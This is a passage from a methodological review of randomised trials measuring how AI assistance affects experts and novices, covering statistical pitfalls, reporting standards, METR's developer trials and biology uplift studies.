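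Neither method removes the noise in the skill score, and this noise also hides real differences. If only half the variation in scores reflects lasting ability, the measured link between skill and benefit is half as strong as the real one, and detecting it takes about twice as many people. Longer or repeated baseline tests reduce this noise and are often cheaper than recruiting more experts.

Another safeguard is to measure outcomes that weren't used to rank the practitioners. In the Alibaba trial, the fall in customer ratings among the best-rated agents may partly reflect regression to the mean. But Ni and colleagues found that when these agents used the assistant, they also spent more time away in other chats, replied more slowly in the later stages and had more customers come straight back. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for these changes, because the researchers hadn't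 ranked agents on any of these measures. Top agents followed the assistant's suggestions less often than others, so disrupted routines seem a more likely cause than over-reliance.

### Choosing tasks and outcomes

If tasks are too easy, experts will get nearly everything right with or without AI. An expert who scores 97 out of 100 unaided can gain at most three points, so the tool will seem to help beginners more even if it would help experts just as much on harder work. Easy tasks can also hide harm, because an expert who has become careless may still pass. A pilot with a few experts will show whether the tasks leave enough room for scores to rise or fall.

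Whether experts appear to gain less than beginners can also depend on whether researchers measure the time saved in minutes or as a percentage. Suppose a tool cuts a beginner's time from 60 minutes to 50 and an expert's from 20 to 10. Both save ten minutes, but the expert's percentage saving is three times as large. If AI makes someone slower, though, the slowdown appears in both measures.

Researchers should choose the main outcome and the definition of an expert before they collect data. Five outcomes and four definitions of skill give 20 possible tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one result with p < 0.05. Even at p < 0.005, the chance would be about 10%. Gelman warns that researchers whose main result fails can use interactions as an "escape valve". *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends that researchers list in advance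 the ways a tool could fail, such as people making less effort or passing on its errors, and how they would detect each one.

A study that measures only speed can miss harm or make it look like a benefit. Ni and colleagues report that the best-rated agents got faster while the quality of their service fell. One solution is to time people until the work meets a fixed standard, as METR did by including corrections after review. Another is to have the work scored by graders who don't know who used AI. Controlling for quality in the time regression doesn't solve the problem, because AI may change quality, and comparing only work of equal quality then removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

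Measuring each step separately can show where a loss occurs. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured this for complex tasks. An expert may plan an experiment faster with AI but spend longer correcting the protocol, and the total time would not show either change.

Some harms appear only after people stop using the tool, so a trial should also include a later test without it. This test needs a comparison group that has not been using AI, which is impossible if everyone switches between conditions. Researchers could randomly assign some people to an AI group and others to work without AI for several months, and flip a coin to decide whether the AI group can use it on each task. Comparing the AI group's tasks with and without access would measure its effect on current work, and comparing both groups on a final test without AI would measure any change in unaided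 skill.

### Why the share of people harmed stays unknown

A trial that tests each person in only one condition usually can't show how many people a tool harmed, even if the trial is perfect and its sample unlimited. Suppose half of a group succeed at a task without AI and half of a similar group succeed with it. The data would be the same whether the tool had no effect on anyone or made everyone who would have succeeded fail and everyone who would have failed succeed.

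Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range that the data can support. If $p_0$ is the success rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\leq\; \text{share harmed} \;\leq\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

A harmed person is someone who would have succeeded without AI but fails with it. The share of people harmed can't exceed the share who succeed without AI or the share who fail with it. If the success rate falls from 90% without AI to 70% with it, the tool must have harmed at least 20% of people.

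Information from before the trial can narrow the range, because researchers can calculate it for each kind of person and then average the results.

| Group | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 70% | 80% | 0 to 20% |
| Juniors (half the sample) | 50% | 90% | 0 to 10% |
| Seniors (half the sample) | 90% | 70% | 20 to 30% |
| Everyone, using experience | 70% | 80% | 10 to 20% |

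*Invented figures.*

The trial's overall result is consistent with no harm at all, but splitting the results by skill shows that the tool harmed at least one person in ten. A good measure of skill therefore lets researchers prove harm that they could not detect from the overall result.

Kallus also extends the method to outcomes that aren't simply success or failure, such as time.

Repeated tasks let researchers estimate AI's average effect on each person, but counting the people who appear harmed can mislead. Becker and colleagues estimated that AI slowed 75% of their developers. Suppose AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%. With a standard error of about 30% for each person, around 71% would have appeared slower and the rest faster. The 75% estimate is therefore compatible with AI having slowed everyone.

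The regression model gives a better estimate, because it separates real variation from noise. It puts the share of people harmed at skill $S$ at

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta + \theta S}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With the earlier values of $\beta = -0.12$ and $\theta = 0.15$, and a $\tau$ of 0.15, AI would slow about 21% of people with average skill and 58% of those one standard deviation above it. These figures depend on personal effects following a bell curve, which a small trial can't check.

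Estimates of AI's effect on each person are averages, so they don't show what happens on a particular task. In the X-ray study, 33 of the radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, which comes closer to showing this. But radiologists may remember a case, and they sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. Having them read some cases twice without AI would show how often they change their minds anyway.

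### What a reanalysis of METR's data can show

In March 2026, TFD reanalysed METR's second trial using a regression on log time that adjusted for the developers' forecasts. Across the whole sample, access to AI cut the time per task by 6%.

TFD then looked at tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time by 12% on these tasks and by 5% on the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence that it is real is weak. TFD doesn't give a margin of error, and if task times varied as much as in the first trial, the difference of seven percentage points would have a standard error of at least eight points.

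TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because higher cut-offs gave larger differences. The cut-off mixes expected benefit with task length. It includes a three-hour task that a developer expected to finish in two hours with AI, a saving of a third, but excludes a 50-minute task that the developer expected to finish in five minutes, a saving of 90%. Grouping tasks by percentage saving, as METR did in its first trial, avoids this problem.

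TFD compared developers by fitting a model with a speed and an AI effect for each one, like $a_j$ and $b_j$. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Partial pooling pulled the 25% towards the average, so it is more believable than the highest raw estimate would be. But it is still the highest of 57 estimates, again with no margin of error.

The top developer's result also can't show whether AI harmed anyone, because harm would appear at the other end of the range. If personal effects are spread symmetrically around the average, as the model assumes, a developer as far below the average as the top one was above it would have taken about 15% longer with AI. Estimates with intervals for the developers who gained least would show whether AI slowed any of them that much.

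TFD's models contain no measure of skill, so they can't show whether AI helped the best developers less. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and the trial had no beginners to compare them with.

The reanalysis also cannot recover the tasks and developers missing from the trial. TFD made a rough estimate by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have had unusually large savings, which raised the overall figure to about 20%. TFD presents this figure as an illustration of how much selection could matter, using assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high number. Different assumptions could give a much lower figure from the same data.

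## Reporting results when some people are helped and others harmed

If a report gives only the average effect, readers may not learn that AI slowed experts down, even when the trial was large enough to show it. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem, because a drug that helps most patients can injure some of them. Their reporting standards cover much of what a study of AI assistance needs to report.

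### What existing standards require

The main checklist for reporting medical trials is CONSORT, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out the 14 items of CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of AI. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the tool they tested, whether it changed during the trial and how much expertise its users needed. They should also report any analysis of the tool's errors or explain why they did none. But CONSORT-AI doesn't require separate results for more and less skilled users, so a report can satisfy every item without showing that experts did worse with the tool.

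*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) addresses selective reporting more directly. Under its checklist, researchers should report harms in the abstract alongside benefits, say so if they observed none, and explain why they left out any outcome and where readers can find the data. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against thresholds, such as reporting only harms that affected at least 5% of participants. In an AI trial, a rule against reporting on groups of fewer than 30 people could similarly hide harm to experts, who are often the smallest group.

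*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has the most specific requirements on experts and harm of the guidance written for human uplift studies. It recommends planning analyses by baseline skill. Researchers should list possible harms in advance, including skill loss and over-reliance, and measure them in the same way with and without AI. They should report all of these harms, whether or not the results are statistically significant, and weigh them against the benefits in the main results instead of a supplement. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines produces better studies.

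| What readers need | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|
| Effect and interval for each skill group | *Principles and Guidelines*: planned subgroups, with a test of the difference |
| Spread between individuals | *Principles and Guidelines*: range of individual effects |
| Time and quality side by side | *Principles and Guidelines*: examine trade-offs between speed and quality |
| Believed and measured benefit | None |
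| Dropout with and without AI | CONSORT: losses in each group, with reasons |
| Tool version and dates | CONSORT-AI: version and any changes. CONSORT: dates of recruitment and follow-up |
| Null, negative and omitted results | CONSORT Harms: report zero events and justify omissions |

*Principles and Guidelines* does suggest collecting participants' perceptions, but only as qualitative data, which can't show the size of a perception gap.

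Researchers follow reporting checklists unevenly. Across 522 medical trials that Junqueira and colleagues reviewed, compliance with the items in an earlier harms checklist ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting had improved only slightly since that checklist was published. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 AI trials and found that the typical one met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements. But the trials often omitted the tool's version, which readers need to judge whether a result still applies.

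### Results that never appear

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their interview study, gives the status of the 16 uplift studies it discusses. Researchers had published nine, were awaiting review of four, and did not expect to publish the other three for commercial or security reasons. The interviews don't show whether those three found gains or losses. But if a sponsor can decide what to publish after seeing the results, readers can't assume that the published studies are typical.

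One interviewee said that researchers can secure the right to publish in their contract if they have enough bargaining power. Another proposed giving full details of sensitive studies only to approved readers. A third complained that AI developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Readers need to know this to compare beginners with experts, and disclosing the time limit wouldn't reveal anything dangerous.

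The name "human uplift study" can suggest that only gains count, and Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer. A title such as "The effect of access to an AI assistant on experienced nurses" doesn't imply that the assistant helped or harmed them.

### How METR chose its headline

In August 2025, METR explained how it chose what to emphasise in its first developer trial. For the main chart, it had considered using "Developers Overestimate Speedup" instead of "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for overestimation was stronger, because the interval for the slowdown came close to zero but was far from the savings developers had expected. Overestimation also seemed more likely to appear in other settings.

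METR nevertheless chose to put the slowdown in the title, because it was confident in the measurement and thought that "overestimate" understated the result. This seems right, because someone who overestimates a benefit may still have received one, so a reader of the other title could have missed that the tools slowed these developers down.

METR also worried about its own expectations. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and the slowdown was in some tension with METR's earlier measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete. If researchers play down a surprising result because they think it is unrepresentative, readers lose evidence that could show the researchers are wrong.

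METR had also learned from its earlier work that a paper's caveats may not reach readers. Many had taken a finding about one kind of software task as a claim about all tasks. METR expected people to share the new chart by itself, so it put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of developers and tasks in its title and subtitle.

Becker and colleagues also listed conclusions that their results don't support. For example, the trial doesn't show that later models would fail to help the same developers on the same projects, or that better prompting or more customised tools couldn't have helped in early 2025.

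### How the limits disappeared

Retellings of METR's study sometimes left out its caveats. In Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalled that developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't. This omits the developers' experience, their familiarity with the projects and the date of the tools. It also describes two groups of people, but the same developers worked with and without AI. METR itself rounded the figure to 20% at the start of its February 2026 update.

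Some people misread the update in the opposite direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten returning developers, its confidence interval included a slowdown, and METR considered the data unreliable. Bowley mentions the unreliability but overstates another problem, writing that developers won't work without AI. Some refused to, but 57 took part in a trial that required them to do so.

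METR (2026) reported "a speedup of -18%" to mean that tasks took 18% less time, but a negative speedup is literally a slowdown. Percentage changes in time and speed also differ. A developer whose tasks take 18% less time completes about 22% more of them per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22), while one whose tasks take 19% more time completes about 16% fewer. Phrases such as "took 19% longer" avoid the ambiguity of "19% slower".

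A short account can include the limits. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives both of METR's later estimates with their intervals, mentions the withheld tasks, and describes the original slowdown as valid for its setting but not a current measure of how AI affects experienced developers. Even one sentence could include the most important limits: "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they could use AI."

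### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented trial in which an AI tool helped novices and slowed experts.

> Access to the AI tool ClaimAid 3.1 saved trainee insurance assessors time but appeared to slow experienced ones. From March to May 2026, 60 first-year trainees and 60 assessors with at least ten years' experience each received 20 routine claims. For each claim, a coin flip decided whether the assessor could use ClaimAid or only their usual software. Before the trial, the researchers defined the groups and predicted that experienced assessors would benefit less. With access, trainees took 20% less time (95% interval 14% to 25% less) and experienced assessors took 9% more (2% to 17% more). There was very strong evidence that the effect differed between the groups (p < 0.001) and suggestive evidence that access slowed experienced assessors (p = 0.01). Effects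 on individual experienced assessors probably ranged from 19% less time to 46% more. Experienced assessors' error rate was 8% with access and 6% without (difference +2 points, −1 to +5), while trainees' was 12% with access and 15% without (−3 points, −7 to +1). Experienced assessors believed access had saved them 10% of their time, and trainees believed it had saved them 25%. Experienced assessors left 14 claims unfinished with access and 12 without, while trainees left 10 with access and 29 without. The tool did not change during the trial. The researchers did not test for skill loss.

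The first sentence gives both effects because the average describes neither group. Across all 120 assessors, access to the tool cut the average time per claim by about 7%, but in a firm where 80% of assessors were experienced, it would increase the average by about 2%. The full report should include the overall average, but not as the headline.

The researchers recruited two distinct groups, so they couldn't choose a dividing line after seeing the results. If they had recruited people with every level of experience, they should have modelled experience as a continuous measure. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* warns that splitting such a measure into categories discards information and that the choice of cut-off can introduce bias.

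The two p-values are for different questions, and the wording reflects the strength of the evidence on each. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends labels such as "suggestive" and "very strong" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant. The first sentence uses "appeared to" because the p-value for the slowdown among experienced assessors is above the paper's threshold of 0.005 for new claims.

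The range of individual effects is much wider than the interval for the group's average. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 28% of the experienced assessors saved time with the tool. The firm might therefore let each assessor test it before deciding who should keep it.

Error rates appear next to times because slower work could have been more careful. The data are consistent with anything from one fewer error per 100 claims to five more, so they don't show that it was. A single score combining speed and accuracy would have hidden this uncertainty. A full report should also separate trivial errors from serious ones. Junqueira and colleagues warn that researchers can obscure a serious harm by grouping it with a mild one, such as bleeding with bruising.

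The experienced assessors believed the tool had saved them time, so the firm can't rely on them to stop using it. The unfinished claims suggest that trainees gave up on difficult ones more often without AI, so the comparison probably understates how much it helped them.

The last sentence keeps readers from assuming that no skill loss occurred just because the report doesn't mention any. Junqueira and colleagues give a medical example of why timing matters. The blood thinner heparin can cause a clotting disorder that develops 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, but one trial checked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Similarly, a test given on the day someone first uses an AI tool can't detect skill loss that would take months to develop.

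### Whether to report small groups

Estimates for small groups can mislead readers. Suppose a trial includes only a few experts, and the estimated effect on them has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Even if the tool has no effect on experts, the trial will show a slowdown of at least 10% about one time in four. The report may include a wide confidence interval, but people can easily repeat the estimate without it, as they did with METR's results. A firm might then withdraw a tool that does its experts no harm.

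Reporting only the significant results would make the problem worse. Suppose a tool slows experts by 5%, and many trials measure this with a standard error of four percentage points. Only about a quarter of the trials will find a significant slowdown, and their estimates will average about 10%, twice the true effect. Readers of the other trials' reports would see no sign of harm.

Results from small samples also become more useful when combined. If ten comparable trials each have a standard error of 15 points, pooling them reduces it to about five, and a true 10% slowdown would then reach statistical significance about half the time. Pooling works only if researchers publish their estimates for experts whether or not they look interesting.

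It is better to report every planned estimate but limit the claims made from it. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, a plan for a survey of cancer-drug trials, describes two ways to judge such claims. One grades a claim's strength, from no claim to a strong one, by its wording and where it appears in the report. The other, ICEMAN, assesses the claim's credibility. Its questions include whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it and whether chance is an unlikely explanation.

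The invented trial does well on the first and third of these questions, so the contrast between trainees and experienced assessors belongs in its headline. METR's finding that developers slowed down more on familiar tasks has some support from earlier studies in which less experienced workers gained the most. But familiarity was one of many explanations examined in a small trial, so Becker and colleagues were right to report the finding as suggestive evidence and leave it out of the main claim.

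Experts and beginners may respond differently even when the evidence for a difference gets a low credibility rating. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review that used the ICEMAN credibility tool, found almost no sign that the nets' effect differed between rural and mixed areas (p = 0.94), but noted that the tool is not meant to rule out a true difference. If a trial includes only a few experts, an accurate report would say that the effect on them is unknown and give the interval. Junqueira and colleagues advise against calling a treatment "safe" because the word can imply an absence of harm, and calling AI assistance "safe for experts" after such a trial would be just as misleading.

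## What biology uplift trials have measured in novices and experts

Biology uplift trials test whether AI helps people with work that could contribute to a biological weapon. Most recruit novices, because governments and AI developers worry that AI could substitute for years of training. Only a few have given AI to trained biologists, usually in groups of a dozen or fewer.

### The studies of 2024

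In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. On written tasks about creating a biological threat, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

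The experts appeared to gain more than the students, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less experienced customer-support agents gained more. But a trial with 25 people in each of four groups can reliably detect a difference between experts' and students' gains only if that difference exceeds about 1.1 standard deviations.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) had small teams plan attacks with or without a language model. Graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. RAND compared whole teams, so the study gives no separate estimate for experts. The study tested only written plans, and the models it used are long outdated.

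### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work tested only novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

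The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result is not evidence that AI made novices worse. Nine people finished, four with AI and five without, which is the most even split possible. If one more person with AI had finished, the two rates would have been almost identical.

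The result doesn't prove that AI had no effect either, because the interval ranges from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's one-sided tests could detect only a benefit, but a one-sided test for harm would not have been significant either (p ≈ 0.5). The tasks were so hard that the main outcome could barely have shown harm. Even if nobody with AI had finished, a one-sided test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.03, or about 0.06 when doubled for a two-sided test.

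People with AI did better on measures of partial progress. In the cell-culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model with partial pooling. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of a positive effect is about 86%. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) This estimate is a better guide than the nine completions because it uses far more of the data. But the researchers chose the model after seeing that too few people had finished for the main result to be informative, and the interval still includes a moderate negative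 effect.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The developers in METR's trial still believed AI had helped them after the trial ended, perhaps because a lost 20 minutes is easier to overlook than a failed sample. The biology participants' loss of confidence isn't a sign of harm, though, since they may have started with inflated hopes.

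### How much wrong advice mattered

Some readers of the trial concluded that novices had failed because they lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one of the five tasks, people had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. This choice requires no manual skill, so AI should have been able to help with it.

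| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

*Counts from the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues.*

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong ones and then used those. The success rate among people who began the physical work with a sound plan is 21% if there were 56 of them, but 41% if there were 29. So lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to, and bad plans explain more. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

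The 41% may overstate what better advice would achieve. The 29 people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest, so others might have done worse at the physical work even with a good plan. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether the models led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested materials sooner than the control group but got them right about equally often. Completing this task was also the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group did worse than the control group.

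Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show a larger benefit.

Tasks that are too easy can also hide an effect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

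### Written tests on which novices beat experts

AI has made a much larger difference on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically each did one long coding task, either with or without AI.

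Zhang and colleagues found that novices were about 5% accurate without AI and just over 17% accurate with it, or roughly three and a half times as accurate. They report the difference as 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Experts had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored them on three. Novices with AI scored 28% on virology questions, compared with 22% for experts, and 41% on questions about human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

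The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study worked without AI, so the study can't show whether AI helps or hinders them. On the pathogen test, the experts scored 31% and the models alone averaged 41%. With access to the same models, the experts might have scored 50%, or they might have accepted wrong answers and scored 25%.

The novices also had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Time alone can't explain the novices' high scores, because novices without AI did badly, but the experts might have scored higher with more time.

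The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, AI alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices must have rejected or garbled many correct answers. This is the opposite of automation bias, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

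On one set of long virology problems, people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. Experts who already know the relevant work are in a similar position, so the result hints that AI may add little for them. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

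### Trials that gave AI to trained scientists

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven leading AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.

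Anthropic has since reported several exercises with trained scientists in its system cards, which describe the testing of each model. The most informative is in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

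| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The 12 biologists who had Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. This is evidence that AI can improve the work of trained scientists on an unfamiliar task. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because a comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. Anthropic also doesn't mention random assignment in its description of the trial.

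The older models show how unstable results from such small groups are. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been no worse, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group had only three.

On average, the biologists with Mythos Preview did no better than the model alone, but they did better than biologists without it, so this is not negative uplift. The best biologist with the model made two critical errors, while every protocol the model wrote alone had at least three. Some biologists may have improved on the model's work while others made it worse, though the best of the biologists' 12 attempts would usually beat the best of the model's five even if the two groups were equally good on average.

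In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The graders also noticed that when people proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. A scientist could lose many hours this way. But Anthropic did not include a comparison group working without AI, so nobody knows whether the biologists would have dropped those ideas sooner on their own.

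### Specialists and generalists

Two later exercises compared specialists with other biologists. In one of them, done for the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with someone skilled in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than all three pairs with one, and Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

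Six teams are too few to support that conclusion. If the graders had ranked them at random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. All the teams had AI, so the ranking could have several causes. AI could have raised the generalists to the specialists' level or made the specialists worse. The generalists might also have won without AI, or had partners who were better at using the model.

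When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, described in a September 2026 card, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', though the specialists did notice a technical trade-off that the model had missed. Together, the exercises suggest that specialists have a small advantage when everyone has AI, but they don't show how large that advantage would be without it.

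Graders of the June exercise estimated that the teams' work would have taken 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long as the 16 hours it took. The exact figure deserves little trust, because METR's trial showed that both developers and outside experts can be wrong about whether AI saves time at all. But their errors were far too small to turn a 36-fold saving into a loss, so the teams very probably did write their plans faster with AI.

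Working faster with a model also doesn't guarantee a good plan. In a newer exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A team that included a subject expert wrote the highest-rated report. The card describes the model as strong at reviewing literature but prone to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

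In the June card, Anthropic also reports a trial in which seven chemists had AI and three had only the internet. The group with AI did significantly better. With three people in the control group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result.

### Experts' own ratings

Anthropic also asks specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence to work with each model and rate how much it helped. In April the median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved the expert meaningful time. In September, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

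The scale can't record negative uplift. A score of 0 means the model gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, so an expert who lost a day to bad advice could not score it any lower. One expert in the April exercise reported that the model had suggested incorrect technical solutions that would have guaranteed failure, but the score would not show this possible harm.

These ratings are also perceptions. Several experts in the April exercise thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. If so, experts will tend to overrate the model on unfamiliar topics and judge it more accurately on topics in their own field.

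Evidence in the later cards suggests that experts get more out of the models. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 performed better for users with more scientific expertise, and in September that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Both findings could be consistent with the April experts' impression. A specialist may get better answers from the model and still gain less, because they could have done more of the work without it.

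These weaknesses matter because Anthropic uses the exercises to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic bases most of its judgment about that model's chemical and biological risk on this kind of testing by people.

### Why written tests and laboratory work give different answers

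Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues a small, uncertain one, although both tested novices with models from around mid-2025. One reason is that a written test measures only part of what laboratory work requires. Roughly,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{sound plan}) \times P(\text{carrying it out, given a sound plan}).$$

A short written test measures something like the first term. In a trial that lasts weeks, people without AI can search, fail and try again, so many of them eventually reach a sound plan too. The second term then limits how many people in either group succeed.

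| Situation | Sound plan, without → with AI | Able to carry it out | Success, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, short written test | 20% → 80% | Not needed | 20% → 80% |
| Novice, eight weeks in a laboratory | 60% → 80% | 10% | 6% → 8% |
| Expert whom AI helps | 80% → 90% | 80% | 64% → 72% |
| Expert whom AI misleads | 80% → 70% | 80% | 64% → 56% |

*Invented figures.*

The fourfold gain on the written test becomes a gain of only a third in the laboratory, where two people in every hundred benefit. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 5,000 participants. Experts can carry out far more of their plans, so the quality of a plan has a larger effect on how often they succeed. Even so, a trial that recorded only one success or failure per expert would need more than 1,000 experts to detect either the gain or the loss in the table.

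Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach these skills better than text, which would explain why both groups valued YouTube highly. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps less in the laboratory.

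Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on hands-on skill as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. This one case shows that a determined person can overcome the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial gives their view some support, since many novices went wrong before manual skill mattered.

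Written tests can also use cleaner data than real laboratory work produces. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) notes that many existing tests use images and charts that scientists selected for publication. Everyday experiments fail or give conflicting results, and a model that reads a clean chart correctly may misread a messy one and mislead the person using it. The new test uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, but it measures only AI agents, not people working with them.

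### What the trials leave out about experts

| Trial | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
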